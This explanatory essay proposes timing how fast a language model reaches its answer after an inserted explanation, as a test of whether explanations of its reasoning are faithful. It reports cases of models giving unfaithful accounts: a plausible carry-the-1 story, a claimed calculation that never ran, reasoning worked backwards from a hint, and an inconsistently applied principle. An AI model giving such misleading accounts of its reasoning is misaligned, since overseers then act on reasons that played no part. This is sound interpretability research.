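# Testing an explanation of a model's reasoning by whether it changes how fast the model reaches its result

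## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

A large language model produces its answers through billions of numerical operations that no programmer wrote and no reader can follow directly. People who rely on the answers often want to know how the model reached them. The model, a person or a piece of software that inspects the model can easily produce an explanation in ordinary language, but that explanation may not be true of the model. Researchers have devised many tests of whether it is. In one possible test, a researcher stops the model partway through a problem, gives it the explanation, and measures whether it then reaches the same answer sooner, later or at the same point as it would have alone.

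A two-digit addition shows why explanations need testing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95 and, when asked how it got there, describes the school method of carrying the 1. That method is mathematically correct, but when the researchers traced the activity inside the model, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, the other works out its last digit exactly, and the model combines the two. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

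### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation describes the process by which the model actually reached its result. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. These definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who objected in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflated the two. The story about carrying the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, a printout of every number inside the model would be complete but unconvincing.

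Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation looks. A person who could judge faithfulness by reading the explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so such ratings measure only plausibility. Comparing the explanation with the correct solution does not help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to include the model's mistake.

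An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for each answer, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the model based its answer on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, meaning help towards a user's goal, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility. Likewise, an explanation given to a model can speed it up by acting as a good hint, without describing anything the model was doing.

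Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is far shorter than the computation behind an answer, so it leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that practically every method of explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They call for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps for one model and task or only for a single input.

### Tokens, activations and steering

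A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce one token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. It then adds the new token to the text and starts again. The model's intermediate state during this computation is a set of numbers called activations. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model whose state after one layer, at one token, consists of 2,048 numbers.

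A model can do only a limited amount of calculation in one pass through its layers, so for harder problems it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This text is called the model's chain of thought, and models that routinely write long ones are called reasoning models. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to a scratchpad, where each partial result the model writes becomes input for the next step. Not all of the work passes through the text, and some designs carry out several steps in the activations alone, which is called latent reasoning.

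Steering means changing a model's course during a run. A researcher can do this by adding text to what the model reads, for instance by inserting a sentence into the chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. *Steering models by editing their chain of thought* points out that the model may ignore the inserted sentence or backtrack, because it clearly didn't write the sentence itself.

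A researcher can also alter the activations directly. Researchers at Anthropic did this while Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, the concept of a rabbit was already active as a rhyme to aim for. When the researchers subtracted that concept, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added the concept of green, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

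### Where explanations come from

Explanations of a model's reasoning come from its chain of thought, accounts it gives afterwards, and interpretability tools, which are software for inspecting the model's internals.

The chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can be part of the process it appears to describe, and sometimes it is. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal activity representing the square root of 64, the intermediate step in its written working. When the problem called for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, picking intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value. The written text looks like working in all three cases. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues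 describe it as an open question whether a chain of thought depicts how the model got its answer or rationalises an answer it got by other means, such as memory.

When a model explains its answer afterwards, as in the story about carrying the 1, it produces the explanation through further computation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that arbitrary input features could influence the model while it writes the explanation, so the process behind the explanation may differ from the one behind the answer.

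A model's explanations of itself can still help predict its answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected explanations from 18 models, some written before the answer and some after it. Other models then used these explanations to predict how the first model would answer a slightly different question. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. They also helped more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. But between 5% and 15% of them led every predictor to a wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the sexes were swapped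 it swerved, which would again kill the men.

Mayne and colleagues also point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two properties. Explanatory faithfulness means that a text accurately describes the model's process, whether or not the model used the text to reach its answer. Causal faithfulness means that the text helped bring about the answer. The definition given above is the explanatory one. The difference matters for experiments on written reasoning, because deleting a sentence from a chain of thought may show that the model was using the sentence without showing whether the sentence was accurate.

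Interpretability tools start from the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match between the original and the rebuilt activation. The text can't be checked against a correct answer because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges, nobody knows beforehand what an activation contains. If the tool describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, that is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders* stops short of calling it false, since nobody can exclude the possibility.

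The tool's descriptions can also be partly right. Vitenko trained such a pair on Qwen3-1.7B and found that it rebuilt activations from web and chat text about twice as well as activations from reasoning (0.63 against 0.30, where 1 is perfect). Just after the model ran into a contradiction in a geometry problem, the tool's description correctly mentioned a contradiction but quoted a sentence that wasn't in the model's working.

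### Why researchers intervene

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it alongside the model's answer. A model that carried the 1 and a model that used Claude's two parallel paths would both answer 95. Yet Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and they left open whether that assumption is valid.

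*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) lists hidden influences on a model's decision, including the training data, the model's general tendencies and random noise in the choice of tokens. An outside observer cannot tell which of these, or which words in the question, drove the result, but can change something and see what happens. In the paper's example, a model judges a story about a colleague, Jordan, and explains its verdict by saying that staying late reads as generous. The experimenter then adds that Jordan acted secretly, and the verdict flips. The added detail caused the flip, so a faithful explanation of the new verdict should mention it. If the model only repeats its point about generosity, the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out that cause.

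The same logic applies to steps inside the model. Claude answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and Anthropic identified an intermediate step that represented Texas. When the researchers replaced the concept of Texas with California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This change is much better evidence that Claude used the Texas step than the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which any plausible explanation would include.

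Researchers can also intervene on the steps that an explanation cites. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes removing a step that supposedly determined the answer, then supplying that step alone. If the explanation is faithful, the removal should lower the model's confidence proportionately, and the step alone should roughly restore the prediction.

A change in the answer is easier to interpret than the absence of one. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) describes a method that erases a reasoning step from the model's parameters and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was relying on the step. If the answer stays the same, the explanation may have been unfaithful, but the erasure may also have failed to remove the step, or the model may have had another valid way to reach the same answer. The share of answers that change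 is therefore a lower bound on how often the explanations are faithful. Kang and colleagues raise another concern about interventions on written reasoning in the title of their paper, which says that measuring the causal effect of a chain of thought alters that effect.

### The speed test and how far researchers have tried it

Most of these interventions test whether the answer changes, but the speed test measures how much more work the model needs to reach the answer it would have reached anyway. A researcher first lets the model finish undisturbed and records its answer, the reference result. In another run, the researcher stops the model at a pause point, steers it with the explanation, and measures the time to result, which is the amount of computation from there to the reference result, counted for instance in tokens. Suppose a model is halfway through solving a quadratic equation by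 factoring. A description of the factoring fits the work already done and may let the model skip ahead. An equally long and correct description of completing the square leads to the same roots, but the model would have to abandon its half-finished work to follow it. This second description serves as a decoy explanation. If, over many problems, descriptions of the model's supposed route reduce the time to result more than decoys do, that is some evidence that those descriptions are faithful.

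A limited search of preprints, web pages and news reports up to December 2026 found no study that runs this whole procedure and no proposal for it. The published experiments each cover part of it.

The nearest experiment is Vitenko's, which began with a tool's written descriptions of the model's activations at 35 points in a single solution, each just before the model wrote a doubt about its work. In the last paragraph of each description, the tool predicted what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a stock prediction that the solution would simply continue, had the tool turn both versions back into activations, and averaged the differences into one fixed direction. Adding this direction at paragraph breaks on the 1,319 GSM8K school math questions cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell more,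 by between 3 and 7 points.

Vitenko aimed to shorten the model's reasoning and did not test whether any description was true. The edited descriptions were deliberately wrong about what the model was about to do, but steering with them still made it faster, largely by suppressing checks. A speedup alone is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and the speed test depends heavily on how well the decoy is matched to the explanation.

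## How the test is run

In the speed test, the researcher stops a model partway through a problem, copies the unfinished run, gives each copy a different text or none, and counts the steps each copy takes to reach the answer. For example, a model might be solving x² − 11x − 60 = 0 by factoring, which means looking for two numbers that multiply to −60 and add up to −11. When the researcher stops it, the model has tried 1 and 60, 2 and 30, and 3 and 20. With no added text, it would soon find 4 and −15, which give the solutions −4 and 15.

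### Recording, pausing and resuming

The researcher stores everything the model writes in the undisturbed run. One run is not enough to establish the reference result, because a language model picks each token partly at random and may do something different next time. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) compares three runs in which the small open model Qwen3-8B looked for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One run reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another started the same way, but the model made a division error, wrongly rejected 97 and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. In the third, the model was still testing small primes when it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens.

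The researcher resumes many copies from the pause point without any added text and uses the answer most of them reach as the reference result. If the copies split evenly between two answers, there is no stable result to time, and the researcher has to choose another pause point or problem. The reference result doesn't have to be correct, as long as the model reaches it reliably.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) carried out the closest published version of these steps in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. They recorded a model's complete reasoning on math and programming problems, cut it at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted a text, let the model continue and counted the tokens it produced after that. They set the cuts as fractions because reasoning length varies widely between models and problems. They used the inserted texts to tell the model to hurry, to make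 it answer at once or to change the problem, so they did not test any explanation.

In the speed test, the pause must come after the model has started on a particular approach and before it has its answer. A late pause can be unsuitable even if the model still has a lot to write, because it may already have the answer. In 1,000 runs of Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko checked what the model would answer if stopped just before a paragraph expressing doubt. The answer was already right before 42.6% of these paragraphs, and in 97% of those cases the checking that followed didn't change it. An explanation inserted at such a point could shorten the checking, but it couldn't make the model reach the answer sooner.

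When the reasoning is written, the researcher can copy the model's state by saving only the question and the text so far, because the model can recompute its activations from them. The copy should match the original token for token, since the same words can often be split into tokens in more than one way. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, therefore rebuilt stopped runs from the stored tokens rather than the text. If a model reasons only in its activations, the researcher has to save the activations.

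The explanation should cover only what the model had done, or was set on doing, at the pause, because an explanation written with hindsight could give away later steps or the answer. The explanation's opening words also matter. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted correct solutions into models' reasoning and opened most of them with "Alternatively," to imitate how the models introduce a new thought. If a researcher opens the explanation this way, every comparison text needs the same opening.

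The researcher then resumes many copies with each text and compares how quickly each group finishes. Comparing the copies with the rest of the original run instead would be a mistake. If the researcher picked that run because it was long and left room for a speedup, part of its length was probably due to chance, so new copies would tend to finish sooner even if the inserted text had no effect.

### Choosing the clock

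The speed test fixes the reference result and counts the work needed to reach it. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) prefer the same approach in *COCO*, which describes a platform for testing programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. A researcher could instead fix the amount of work and compare the values the programs find, but if one program finds a value half as large as another's, nobody can say in general how much harder that was. Counting the work needed to reach a fixed value supports statements such as "twice as fast".

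The test counts steps rather than seconds. Hansen and colleagues point out that running time depends on the machine, the programming language and the style of the code. A language model may also take longer to produce the same tokens when its server is busy, so an explanation could appear to slow the model down only because other people were using the server.

The unit for measuring speed depends on how the model works. For written reasoning, the natural unit is the token. For models with recurrent depth, which pass their state through the same layers several times before producing a token, the researcher can count loops. For a program that searches through candidate solutions, the unit is the search step. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013) recommends this unit for programs that try to satisfy a set of logical conditions. If a model submits complete answers to an automatic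 checker until one passes, the researcher can count attempts. This unit is coarse, since an explanation might shorten the model's working by half a page without changing how many answers it submits.

Token counts can also be misleading. A model that reads a terse explanation may imitate its style and write the same calculation in fewer tokens. The same content can also take a different number of tokens in another language, and Vitenko found that steering at full strength made Qwen3-1.7B switch into Chinese in 37% of its runs on hard problems. Token counts from different models aren't directly comparable, because each model family splits text differently.

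The count also has to include everything the model writes after the pause. When Wu and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning early, the models often carried on reasoning inside their answers, which became up to ten times as long as usual. On programming tasks, they reasoned in code comments. Counting only the text marked as reasoning would have shown a large reduction in reasoning that had not happened.

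The researcher must also decide when to stop timing. Hansen and colleagues stop timing a search program when it first hits the target. A language model may mention the right number in passing, drop it and return to it much later, so the first mention doesn't reliably show that it has reached its result. The researcher can instead time the model until its final answer, but this includes any time it spends checking. Another method is to make side copies of the run at regular intervals, have each one answer at once, and find the earliest point from which every answer matches the reference result. Carlon and colleagues used such forced answers and caution that they show which answer is available, not when the model decided on it. Recording both times helps distinguish a model that found its answer earlier from one that only stopped sooner.

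Reading the inserted text also takes computation. If all the comparison texts have the same length, reading each one takes the same amount, and the researcher can start counting at the end of the text.

### Adding the explanation or replacing the state

The test has two versions. In the add version, the researcher leaves the model's state intact and puts the explanation after it. The model solving the quadratic still has the three pairs it has tried, and it now also has the explanation that it is looking for two numbers with a product of −60 and a sum of −11. It can continue without using the explanation.

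In the replace version, the researcher deletes the model's working and gives the model only the question and the explanation. Anything the model needs from the first half of the run now has to come from the explanation. If the explanation leaves out the pairs that failed, the model will probably try them again. The researcher also has to clear the activations from earlier tokens, which language models usually keep in memory to avoid computing them twice. If these stayed in place, the model could go on using its old work even after the text was deleted.

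The replace version yields a measure called retained progress, the share of the work done before the pause that survives the replacement. It needs three times. T_restart is the time the model takes when it starts again from the question alone. T_intact is the time from the pause with the state untouched, and T_explained is the time with the explanation in place of the state. Retained progress is then

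R = (T_restart − T_explained) / (T_restart − T_intact)

Suppose the model needs 100 steps from the start, 40 from the pause with its state intact, and 55 with the explanation in place of that state. The intact state saves 100 − 40 = 60 steps and the explanation saves 100 − 55 = 45, so R = 45/60 = 0.75. R would be 0 if the explanation saved no steps and 1 if it saved as many as the intact state.

Interpretability researchers use a ratio of the same form to check whether a small part of a model accounts for a larger effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applies it to steering. The ratio is 0 at the effect measured without steering and 1 at the effect of steering the whole model, so it gives the share of the difference that a chosen set of connections produces on its own.

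R can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the explanation included the two solutions and the model finished in 5 steps, R would be 95/60, or about 1.6. If the explanation misled the model and it took more than 100 steps, R would be negative.

A high R is also weak evidence if a description of a different route would score nearly as well. Suppose the researcher replaced the state with an account of completing the square, and the model finished in 58 steps. R would then be 0.70, so only 0.05 of the original 0.75 would depend on describing the route the model actually took.

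R is least reliable when the pause comes early. An error of 2 steps in T_explained changes R by 0.4 if the model has done 5 steps' worth of work, but by about 0.03 if it has done 60.

When the researcher replaces activations instead of text, a tool has to convert the explanation back into activations, and its errors also lower R. Vitenko's tool was weak at rebuilding activations from reasoning, and it covers only one layer and one token of the model's state. With such a tool, an accurate explanation could score badly because the conversion failed.

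### The comparison texts

A change in speed could come from the interruption, the extra text or general help with the problem. The researcher needs comparison texts to separate these effects from the effect of describing the model's own reasoning.

The simplest comparison is a copy that resumes with no added text. It shows how long the model would have taken from the pause, but the steered copies differ from it in two ways, because they received both an interruption and an explanation.

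Irrelevant text of the same length as the explanation shows the effect of an interruption, but its content can also affect the result. Carlon and colleagues replaced models' stopped reasoning with other material of equal length and made the models answer. Reasoning taken from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points compared with the original reasoning, for both models they tested. Shuffled or random tokens lowered it less. Fluent text about something else can evidently mislead a model more than gibberish does, so an explanation may look helpful by comparison merely because it is on topic.

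Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, found the same weakness in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models usually recognised an irrelevant passage as unhelpful when asked to judge it, but tended to carry on with it when the researchers inserted it into the models' reasoning. Larger models handled short passages worse than smaller ones did. The researchers also wrote 15 filler passages made up of phrases such as "let me break this down step by step", with no content about any problem. Such filler is probably a better control for length, since it gives the model no other topic to follow.

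The most important comparison is with a decoy explanation, which has to match the real one in length and helpfulness. For the quadratic, the decoy would tell the model to complete the square by adding 30.25 to both sides of x² − 11x = 60. If the decoy speeds up the model as much as the real explanation does, the speedup shows only that the model can use a hint.

It is difficult to make the explanation and the decoy equally helpful. The decoy should take the model as far towards the solution as the explanation does, so if the explanation includes an intermediate result, the decoy needs one of similar value. Researchers can draw decoys from other runs in which the same model solved the same problem differently. They can also give both texts to copies of the model that haven't started on the problem and see whether they help equally. This check is imperfect, because a model that usually factors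 may benefit more from advice to factor even before it begins.

A better safeguard is to test both descriptions on runs in which the model was factoring and on runs in which it was completing the square. Each description then serves as the explanation for one kind of run and as the decoy for the other. If the description of factoring is simply clearer, it will help in both kinds of run, and that advantage will cancel out, leaving only the advantage that depends on the match between description and run.

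A false explanation contains an error that leads away from the reference result. For example, it might have the model look for two numbers that add up to +11, which would reverse the signs of both solutions. False explanations mainly serve to check whether inserted text affects the model at all. If a false explanation makes no difference, the model is probably not using the insertions, and the lack of an effect from the real explanation is weak evidence against it. Yang and colleagues produced false reasoning by having a small, error-prone model solve each question five times and keeping an attempt that ended on a wrong answer. They also had a model alter each question slightly and then collected reasoning about the altered version. Inserting either kind of false reasoning lowered accuracy.

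The bare answer is the text "x = −4 or x = 15" without any explanation of how to reach it. Explanations often mention or imply the answer, and this comparison shows how much of the saving the answer alone would produce. When Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues inserted the full correct solution, including the answer, into three models' reasoning on competition problems, the models often continued for thousands of tokens and sometimes rejected the solution. In one case, a model accepted the answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, and gave its limited time as a reason. The researcher therefore needs to measure how long each model continues after a bare answer, rather than assume it stops immediately.

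Steering through activations needs equivalent controls, so Vitenko replaced irrelevant text with random directions, added at the same points and with the same strength. At full strength, the added numbers were as large as the state they changed, and a disturbance of that size could affect the model whatever its content. Vitenko did not test generic hand-written text that was not based on the tool's descriptions, so the experiment does not show whether the descriptions contributed anything that a stock phrase about continuing the solution would not have.

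### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. After the pause, the model needs an average of 40 more steps to reach its result with no added text, 42 with irrelevant text of equal length, 25 with the explanation, and 26 with the decoy.

The explanation reduces the number of steps from 40 to 25, a saving of 15. Irrelevant text adds 2 steps, so the saving compared with irrelevant text is 17. The decoy, which describes a route the model wasn't taking, still saves 14 steps. Only 1 of the 15 steps saved is therefore specific to the explanation, and nearly all of the benefit came from receiving a good hint about the problem.

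Even that one-step advantage might be chance, or the explanation might be a slightly better hint than the decoy. To check the second possibility, the researcher would look at runs in which the model was completing the square. If the description of factoring was also one step ahead in those runs, its advantage would have nothing to do with the method the model was using. If the description of completing the square was ahead instead, that would support the idea that a description works better when it fits the work the model has already done.

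### Runs that never reach the result

Some resumed copies end on a different answer, and others reach the length limit before finishing. Neither kind has a time to result. Leaving them out and averaging the rest causes selection bias, because the inserted text can affect which copies succeed.

Suppose ten copies resume without added text and all reach the reference result after 40 steps. Another ten receive an explanation; five of them reach the result after 20 steps, and the other five are still running at a limit of 100. The explanation has kept half of the copies from reaching the result within the limit, but an average over only the successful copies would fall from 40 steps to 20, as if the model's speed had doubled.

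The runs that drop out are usually unrepresentative. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones in nearly all the models it covered. If the reference result is the correct answer, leaving out the failures tends to remove long runs and make the group look faster. Restricting the comparison to runs still in progress also distorts the sample. When Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a set of graduate-level science questions, it was still reasoning after 8,192 tokens in only 18.7% of runs, and those runs were on questions that took it unusually long.

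The solution is to keep every copy in the count. For each step, the researcher plots the share of all copies that have reached the reference result by then. Hoos and Stützle measure search programs this way, dividing the successes so far by the total number of runs, including failures. In the invented case, half of the copies with the explanation have reached the result by step 30, and none of those without it have. By step 50, the share with the explanation is still half, but all the copies without it have reached the result.

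When two curves of success rate against steps cross, comparing them at a single step can be misleading. Hoos and Stützle show two search programs working on the same problem. The first is more likely to have found a solution up to about 120 steps, but its success rate levels off at around 9%. The second starts slowly and keeps improving. A researcher who stopped both at 100 steps would prefer the first program, while one who waited until 200 would prefer the second.

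Jiang and colleagues divide runs into right, wrong and unfinished at each number of tokens. The speed test needs the same division, with "reached the reference result" in place of "right". It separates unfinished copies from those that gave another answer because only the unfinished ones could still reach the reference result with more tokens. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, because giving either answer rules out the other.

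Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, gives a medical example of ignoring this. The data came from 81 patients who had received a transplant and might relapse or die from the treatment. One common method counts patients who died from the treatment as if they had left the study and could still relapse. It put the three-year rates at 58% for death from treatment and 50% for relapse, which add up to 108% even though some of the patients were alive and free of disease. When Kim treated the two outcomes as alternatives, the rates were 50% and 30%.

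A researcher can avoid this error by simple counting if all the copies in a speed test have the same limit. Otherwise, the analysis needs a method designed for competing risks.

A single number can be useful alongside the curves. Hansen and colleagues imagine restarting a program after each failure until it succeeds, and add up all the steps. In the invented case, half of the copies with the explanation fail, so each success of 20 steps comes with an average of one failure of 100 steps. The expected total is 120 steps, against 40 without the explanation. On this measure, the explanation makes the model three times slower, although the successful copies were twice as fast. The total depends on the step limit, and would have been 70 if the researcher had stopped the copies at 50 steps.

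### Sample size and predictions

The difference between the explanation and the decoy is likely to be small, so detecting it will probably take many runs. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × s²/d² runs, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much runs vary, and d is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

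Suppose the standard deviation in the worked example is 10 steps. Fewer than ten copies in each group would then be enough to detect the raw saving of 15 steps, but detecting the one-step difference between the explanation and the decoy would take about 1,600. A study large enough to show that an explanation speeds up a model may therefore be far too small to show that the explanation is faithful.

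More copies of one run make the estimate for one pause point more precise, but they can't make up for having too few problems, because the next problem may come out differently. In one experiment, Carlon and colleagues ran each of 500 questions eight times under each instruction. They estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of questions and runs from the data. Wu and colleagues ran each problem in one small set of competition questions 16 times because the results varied so much, and ran each problem in the larger sets once.

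The researcher should compare the texts within each problem before averaging across problems, because pooling can hide differences between problems. Hoos and Stützle pooled a search program's runs on 100 random problems, and in the combined data it looked best to give up and restart after about 750 steps, even though individual problems had no best time to restart. This apparent optimum arose because the data mixed easy and hard problems, and restarting at that point favoured the easy ones. In a speed test, an explanation that helped only on easy problems could likewise look generally helpful in pooled data.

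Finally, the researcher should write down the prediction before resuming any copies. For the quadratic, the prediction might be that copies stopped while factoring will reach −4 and 15 sooner with the account of factoring than with the account of completing the square. The researcher should also decide in advance on the texts, the rule for choosing pause points, the unit of time, the limit and the smallest difference that would count. Otherwise, the researcher could easily try several decoys and report the one that makes the explanation look best.

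The plan also needs to state how often steered copies may fail to reach the reference result before a speed gain no longer counts. Vitenko set a similar tolerance for accuracy before testing. A method passed only if the whole 95% interval for its change in accuracy lay above −2 percentage points.

Testing many pause points and texts makes it more likely that one of them will appear to work by chance. The researcher has to allow for every comparison, including those that show no effect. In Carlon and colleagues' experiment with 500 questions, one instruction raised accuracy by 3.8 points, with an interval of 2.1 to 5.6 when they considered that result alone. After they allowed for all 16 comparisons in the experiment, the interval widened to between 1.7 and 6.0.

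## What a faster, slower or unchanged run can show

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. Sun points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions. The speed test assumes that a model can make better use of a text that fits its half-finished work than of an equally good text that doesn't. Even if that is right, a text can change a model's speed for reasons unrelated to whether it describes the model accurately.

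### When the run is faster

A speed-up may mean that the explanation matches the model's method. For example, a model solving a quadratic by testing factor pairs might generate tokens about whether to switch to the quadratic formula, and an explanation that describes factoring could lead it to skip them.

The explanation may also have given away the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school math questions, with every step correct but a wrong answer in the last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A model with 14 billion did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. These rates may not apply to a paused model, which still has reasoning to do, because Garcia's models answered after reading a finished solution. But they suggest that a stray answer in an explanation is a bigger problem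 with small models, such as the one Vitenko steered.

A text can also give the model a faster method than the one it was using. If a model is working slowly through factor pairs and reads a false account of its reasoning that describes the quadratic formula, it might switch to the formula and finish sooner.

Often a run may be faster because the model stops checking its answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after reaching their final answer. A text that only cut this part short could nearly halve the length of a run without containing any information about the problem. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less likely saved about 1,000 tokens per response on a set of math problems and barely changed accuracy.

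The tone of an explanation could have the same effect. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata stopped nine models at five points in their own correct reasoning, altered the text and let them continue. In one alteration, another model paraphrased the text, keeping the content but removing most of the hedging. Seven of the nine models then wrote shorter reasoning. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% in undisturbed reasoning to less than 8% after a paraphrase, and accuracy fell more consistently than with any other alteration. Explanations usually have the same assured tone, so a decoy must have it too.

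Recording both when the answer settles and when the model stops partly separates these causes, but locating the settling point takes care. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, the answer changed and soon changed back about three times per run. The researchers therefore also analysed the runs with a rule that accepts a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row.

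### When the run is slower

A false explanation can slow a model down because the model follows it for a while or spends time refuting it. When von Recum and colleagues inserted an invented mathematical fact, reasoning became 11% to 66% longer in eight of the nine models.

A true statement can also slow a model down if its wording is unfamiliar. The same researchers inserted a correct next step written by a different model. The problem placed a 5 in front of a two-digit number, and the inserted step wrote the new number as 500 + 10a + b. The paused model responded with "Wait", judged the step correct, and then still used tokens to work through an example with the number 23. Correct steps of this kind changed the length of the reasoning by roughly zero to 14% in the same eight models.

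The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after almost any interruption. Its reasoning grew by 404% after a correct step and by 392% after a false fact, so its slowdowns don't show whether the inserted text was true. Across all nine models, a correct step lengthened the reasoning by 50% on average, but without Phi-4-reasoning-plus the average is 6%. A researcher who reported only the overall average would conclude that true insertions are very disruptive, when they have little effect on most models.

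A faithful explanation may even prevent the model from reaching the reference result. Suppose the model has misread −11 as +11 and is heading for the wrong solutions. An accurate explanation has to include the misreading, and after reading it, the model may correct the mistake. The speed test would count this as a failure to reach the reference result, although the explanation was right.

### When nothing changes

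A text has no effect if the model already has the information, as it does whenever it settled on its answer before the pause. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed during reasoning in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. Garcia, by contrast, found that models had settled on their answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Datta and colleagues included multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess before it reasons, and the answer never changed on about half of them. Garcia worked mainly with math problems that require calculation. A pause point that suits one kind of task may therefore come too late for another.

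The model may also ignore the text. Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured how much models use their own reasoning steps by slightly changing the numbers in a step and recording how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. For a Qwen-2.5 model on competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 12% of the steps in which the model checked its own work scored below 0.005. A model that makes so little use of some of its own checks could easily ignore a paragraph written by a researcher.

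The explanation may also be too general to save the model any work. "The model is solving a quadratic equation by looking for the values of x" is true of every run, whatever method the model uses.

These causes would produce different results in other versions of the test. If the model already had the information, adding the explanation to its state saves no time, but replacing the state with the explanation should save a good deal, because the information would otherwise be lost. An empty explanation saves no time in either version. If the model ignores inserted text, a false explanation will have no effect either. The average can also stay unchanged because some copies finish sooner and others later, so the researcher should look at the whole spread of times.

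### How the saving should change as the pause moves

A faithful explanation should sometimes leave the model's speed unchanged. If it accurately describes work the model has already finished and still has in its context, reading it saves almost no steps. A decoy might still slow the model down by drawing it onto another route, in which case the model finishes faster with the explanation than with the decoy, even though the explanation didn't speed it up. If the explanation accurately describes work the model has yet to do and includes the results, it should save about as many steps as it covers. If it only names the method, the model still has to do the calculations and will save fewer steps.

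The expected saving can be written as a function of the pause point. Suppose the explanation covers the work from step a to step b, and the researcher pauses the model after step p. Before the model starts on this work, the text can save all b − a steps. Partway through, it can save only the b − p steps that remain. After step b it can save none. Ignoring the cost of the interruption, the saving is

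S(p) = b − max(a, p) if p is less than b, and 0 otherwise.

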